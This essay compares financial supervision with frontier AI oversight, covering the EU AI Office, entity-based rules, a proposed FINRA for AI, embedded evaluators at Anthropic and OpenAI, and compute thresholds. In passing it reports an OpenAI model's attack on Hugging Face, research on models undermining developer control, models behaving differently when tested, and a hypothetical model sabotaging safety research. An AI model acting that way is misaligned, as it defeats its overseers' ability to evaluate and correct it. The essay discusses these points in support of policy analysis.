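Export controls may apply more broadly to a developer's staff than to its customers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that a foreign employee who handles a model's weights probably receives the technology itself. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff until a second letter exempted them for Mythos on June 26. But controlling who may see a model is a poor substitute for checking whether it is safe, and a company with only American staff could carry on as before.

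No federal agency has jurisdiction to inspect an internally used model for safety or to stop its use, and California fills only part of the information gap. The accord covers training, so its auditors might see models that are never sold, but the developer chooses the auditor. Most early experiments endanger nobody, and examiners with access to unreleased models could leak secrets, so there are reasons to leave early research alone. Those reasons are weaker once a model does much of a company's daily work. Supervision that starts at release also gives a developer a reason to keep a risky model internal for longer.

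### The EU's AI Office

The European Union also divides oversight, with separate bodies checking medical devices and supervising banks. But its AI Office, part of the European Commission, is directly responsible for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and seek to have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3 percent would be $60 million.

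Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, a training threshold of 10^25 calculations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's law is less complete on internal use, because it mostly applies to models that a company puts on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before that. The law can cover a company's own use of a model if that use is essential to a product sold in Europe or affects people's rights there. The AI Office would probably have no authority over a model that a San Francisco company used only for its own research.

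## What the financial cases suggest for AI oversight

Many proposals for AI oversight copy something that finance already has: supervision of whole firms, a council of agencies, a shared data office, an industry self-regulator, or examiners who work inside the company. Each has a mixed record in finance.

### Supervising the whole developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Its sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

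Their main reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. Suppose a developer has one model that can work alone for days but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has learned from dangerous biological data. Each might pass a safety test, but together they could do what neither could alone. A developer might also fail to stop a foreign government from stealing its training methods, which would be dangerous even if its own models were safe.

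Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that separate rules for each use of AI often burden the wrong people. A Texas bill under consideration until March 2025 would have required many employers to write a risk assessment for any AI that materially affected who got a job. They argue that the bill might have covered an employer that only advertised a vacancy on social media, because the site's software decides who sees the advertisement.

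AIG supports the case for supervising whole firms. No agency could set rules for its credit default swaps, but the Office of Thrift Supervision could examine the parent company that guaranteed them. But it examined the company badly, and the SEC did little better with Bear Stearns. Supervising a whole firm can let a regulator find a danger in an unregulated product, but this helps only if its staff understand the product and are willing to act.

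Banks also moved risk outside the supervised firm by putting mortgages into conduits. An AI developer could similarly hand its riskiest research to an affiliate that spends $900 million a year, unless the law counted related companies' spending together.

Small developers are a harder problem. A company that built a dangerous model for $100 million, perhaps by copying a larger one's abilities, would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan see leaving out startups as an advantage, because regulators could then concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, argues for counting the calculations used in training instead. These are fairly easy to measure and closely related to a model's abilities, though CSET cautions against relying on them alone.

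The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that meet both a training test and a revenue test, so they leave out a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A law could instead cover companies that meet either test.

### A council and an incident office

Congress could set up a council of AI agencies modeled on FSOC. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) rejects this approach because such committees have proved cumbersome. An AI council would probably be weaker than FSOC, which can at least place a dangerous company under Federal Reserve supervision. No federal agency supervises AI developers, so an AI council could not place a dangerous developer under similar supervision.

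The financial evidence for a shared data office is better. The Office of Financial Research can now add up one hedge fund's loans from many dealers, and an AI office could add up one model's errors across reports if every report named the model and version.

Suppose an update makes X-ray software miss 3 percent of fractures instead of 2 percent. A hospital that sees 200 fractures a month would miss about six instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 50 such hospitals, the monthly total would rise from about 200 to 300, which would be hard to explain by chance. If banks reported more wrongful loan refusals after the same update, the office could also connect the two problems.

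The Office of Financial Research (OFR) has lost much of its staff even though banks pay for it, so an industry levy would not protect an AI office from similar cuts. The OFR also waited nine years for its full repo data. Requiring AI companies by law to report from the beginning would at least avoid a similar delay.

Outsiders often need a company's cooperation to investigate an AI incident. The nonprofit evaluator METR was one of the organizations that investigated an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and its staff read thousands of logs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

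### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join and pay for it. Thomas proposed a similar body for frontier AI in April 2026. Google and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, backed the idea that summer, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body, which would report to the SEC.

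Thomas's design would require every frontier developer to follow the body's rules. Even models meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests, which would fill the largest gap in current American oversight. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would be very unlikely to allow for civil servants. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor could write one.

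Most of the board would be independent of the industry, and only the board could remove its members. Thomas relies on this removal rule because the president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies. Writers at the Cato Institute and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also describe FINRA as a way for rules to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

Self-regulators in finance have sometimes been too close to their members. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide by avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. An extra eighth on 1,000 shares came to $125. Two academics exposed the pattern in 1994. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police the dealers, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

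The National Futures Association, another self-regulator, was responsible for auditing Peregrine Financial and missed its forged bank statements for years. These cases support Thomas's demand for a strong government supervisor, but the SEC, which supervised the NASD, intervened there only after investors had overpaid for years.

Capture is a greater danger in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have fewer than ten, so each member would matter much more to it. The advocacy group ARI says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

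Compulsory membership would, however, prevent American AI developers from switching supervisors as Countrywide did when it moved to the OTS, because they would have no rival self-regulator to join. Thomas would also fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that it would depend less on any one developer.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free markets, describes the idea as a middle option between laissez-faire and top-down control. Courts do not let a private body impose binding rules without government approval, so Thomas would have the supervisor approve every rule. Congress would have to pass a law to make membership in such a body compulsory. Until then, Thomas suggests, the government could limit its AI purchases to developers that follow the body's standards.

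### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station at the largest banks.

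Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a strong argument for such access. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's staff hoped to do this work themselves, so they had a stake in the argument.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

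The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Anthropic's consent | A six-week agreement |
| What they can see | Any of the bank's books and records | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
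| Publication | Reports and ratings are normally secret | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Who chooses the staff | The regulator | METR and Anthropic agree to work together | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Payment by the company | Fees to some regulators | None | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
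| Power to order changes | Yes, through the regulator | None | None |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A bank, by contrast, could not stop a regulator from using what its staff told an examiner.

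METR published its first findings under the Anthropic arrangement on November 5. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to publish its broad conclusions and say that the redactions mattered.

METR used that freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed such a review under the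 previous terms, although it made no redactions to theirs.

METR can therefore tell the public more than a bank examiner normally can, but it cannot make Anthropic do anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* warns that supervisors who cannot threaten punishment could become "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure".

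The SEC's programme for investment banks had the same weakness, since the firms volunteered for it and could leave. Legal power does not guarantee good supervision either, as Silicon Valley Bank showed. In June 2026, GAO renewed its concern that the FDIC does not require case managers to rotate between banks (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that bank regulators have also made it harder for examiners to issue warnings. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to drop the new limits because of cyber risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

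The best arrangement would probably combine METR's freedom to publish with a bank examiner's legal right of entry, backed by an agency that can order changes.

### How long finance took

New financial products have sometimes waited decades for a settled federal regulator.

| Product | First appeared | Settled federal regulator | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-index futures | February 1982 | January 1983, when the Shad-Johnson accord became law | 11 months |
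| Swaps | About 1981 | July 2010, though the SEC did not register dealers until 2021 | 29 years |
| Stablecoins | 2014 | July 2025, with the law taking effect in January 2027 | 11 years |
| Spot crypto exchanges | 2010 | None | 16 years so far |

These products are in the table because they caused disputes, so their delays are longer than usual. The SEC regulated the first American exchange-traded fund from the day it opened, because the fund plainly fitted an existing category. The dispute over index futures was settled quickly, partly because the SEC and the CFTC had already spent seven years fighting over similar products. In 2000, Congress chose to keep regulators out of swaps.

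If Congress took as long to give frontier models a settled federal regulator as it did for stablecoins, it would finish in about 2033, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long given about even odds that "minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the thinking tasks people typically can, will exist by 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects the full automation of work only in the 2040s.

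A regulator that arrived in 2033 could easily be five years too late for the change it was meant to oversee on Legg's forecast, but would have several years to prepare on Erdil's. A delay as long as the one for swaps would last until about 2051, after both forecast dates. Congress can move faster after a disaster, as when it passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman failed, but relying on that is dangerous.

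### Definitions that age

Congress revisits these laws so rarely that an early definition may have to last for decades. The 1974 definition of a commodity included almost anything on which people might later trade futures, so the CFTC could apply it to bitcoin 41 years later without any change in the law. But the definition was so broad that it also covered things other agencies regulated, which led to many of the disputes between the CFTC and the SEC.

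Computing thresholds in AI law have the opposite problem. A limit of 10^26 calculations is precise, but better training methods can make it obsolete. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability halves each year, a model that takes 10^26 today would take a quarter of that in two years, and a dangerous new model could fall below the limit. Cheaper computers would also let more companies train models above the limit, including models no longer close to the frontier.

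This began to happen before any such American law was in force. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold. That month OpenAI introduced o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics by spending longer on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. Caputo (2025) similarly warns of serious consequences for rules that assume pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, will keep growing.

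People can disagree even about how to count the computation used to train a model. A training run may fail halfway and restart, or one model may write the examples used to train another. If a law doesn't say whether to count the computation used by the failed run or the first model, a developer can choose the counting method that keeps it under the limit, much as banks chose the legal form that required the least capital.

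A law can let officials update the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The group wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous abilities. Such a definition would be closer to the real concern but harder to apply, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. They would also have a reason not to look for abilities that brought them under the law.

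A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, forces legislators to reconsider the law. The stopgap ban on single-stock futures had no such date and lasted eighteen years. Congress did set dates for reviewing the CFTC, and it rewrote the law during several of those reviews, including in 1982 and 2000. The 2000 review led Congress to exclude most swaps from the law, so a sunset clause also gives lobbyists a regular chance to influence legislation. The CFTC's last authorization ran out in 2013, and Congress has kept the agency running through annual budgets. If the CFTC's legal powers had expired on the same date, futures markets could have lost their regulator because Congress couldn't agree.

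A law that requires officials to review its threshold every year, and that stays in force until Congress replaces it, would limit the risks of an outdated threshold and a gap in oversight.

### Where the comparison fails

Bank capital ratios can mislead, as they did at Bear Stearns, but examiners and bankers at least agree on what the ratios measure. AI developers and their evaluators have no similar number. METR wrote that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence they had seen.

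AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work with OpenAI. Bank supervisors have never had to solve this problem, because a loan's quality doesn't change when an examiner reviews it.

Because there are few frontier AI developers, a regulator could put a team inside every one of them, which would be impossible with thousands of banks. But researchers discovered that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones only by comparing thousands of examinations, and nobody could do the same with five companies. The FDIC can close a failed bank on a Friday and usually sell it to another bank by Monday, but if a regulator had to shut down one of five AI developers, the businesses that used its models might not find a suitable replacement.

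AI developers receive nothing comparable to deposit insurance, so they have less reason than banks to accept supervision. Congress could offer them other benefits, such as government contracts, an antitrust exemption for joint safety work, or protection from conflicting state rules. Each of these has drawbacks, as deposit insurance does.

Financial failures also tend to cause losses that someone can count. An investor notices when a fund breaks its promise to repay $1 a share, and an accountant can eventually work out how much is missing. But if a spy copies an AI model, the developer still has the original and may not know about the theft. A model that quietly sabotages safety research might even raise its developer's profits. FTX's customers got their dollars back, but nobody could reverse an epidemic that an AI model had helped to start. Regulators therefore can't rely on learning from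 AI disasters nearly as much as they did from financial ones.
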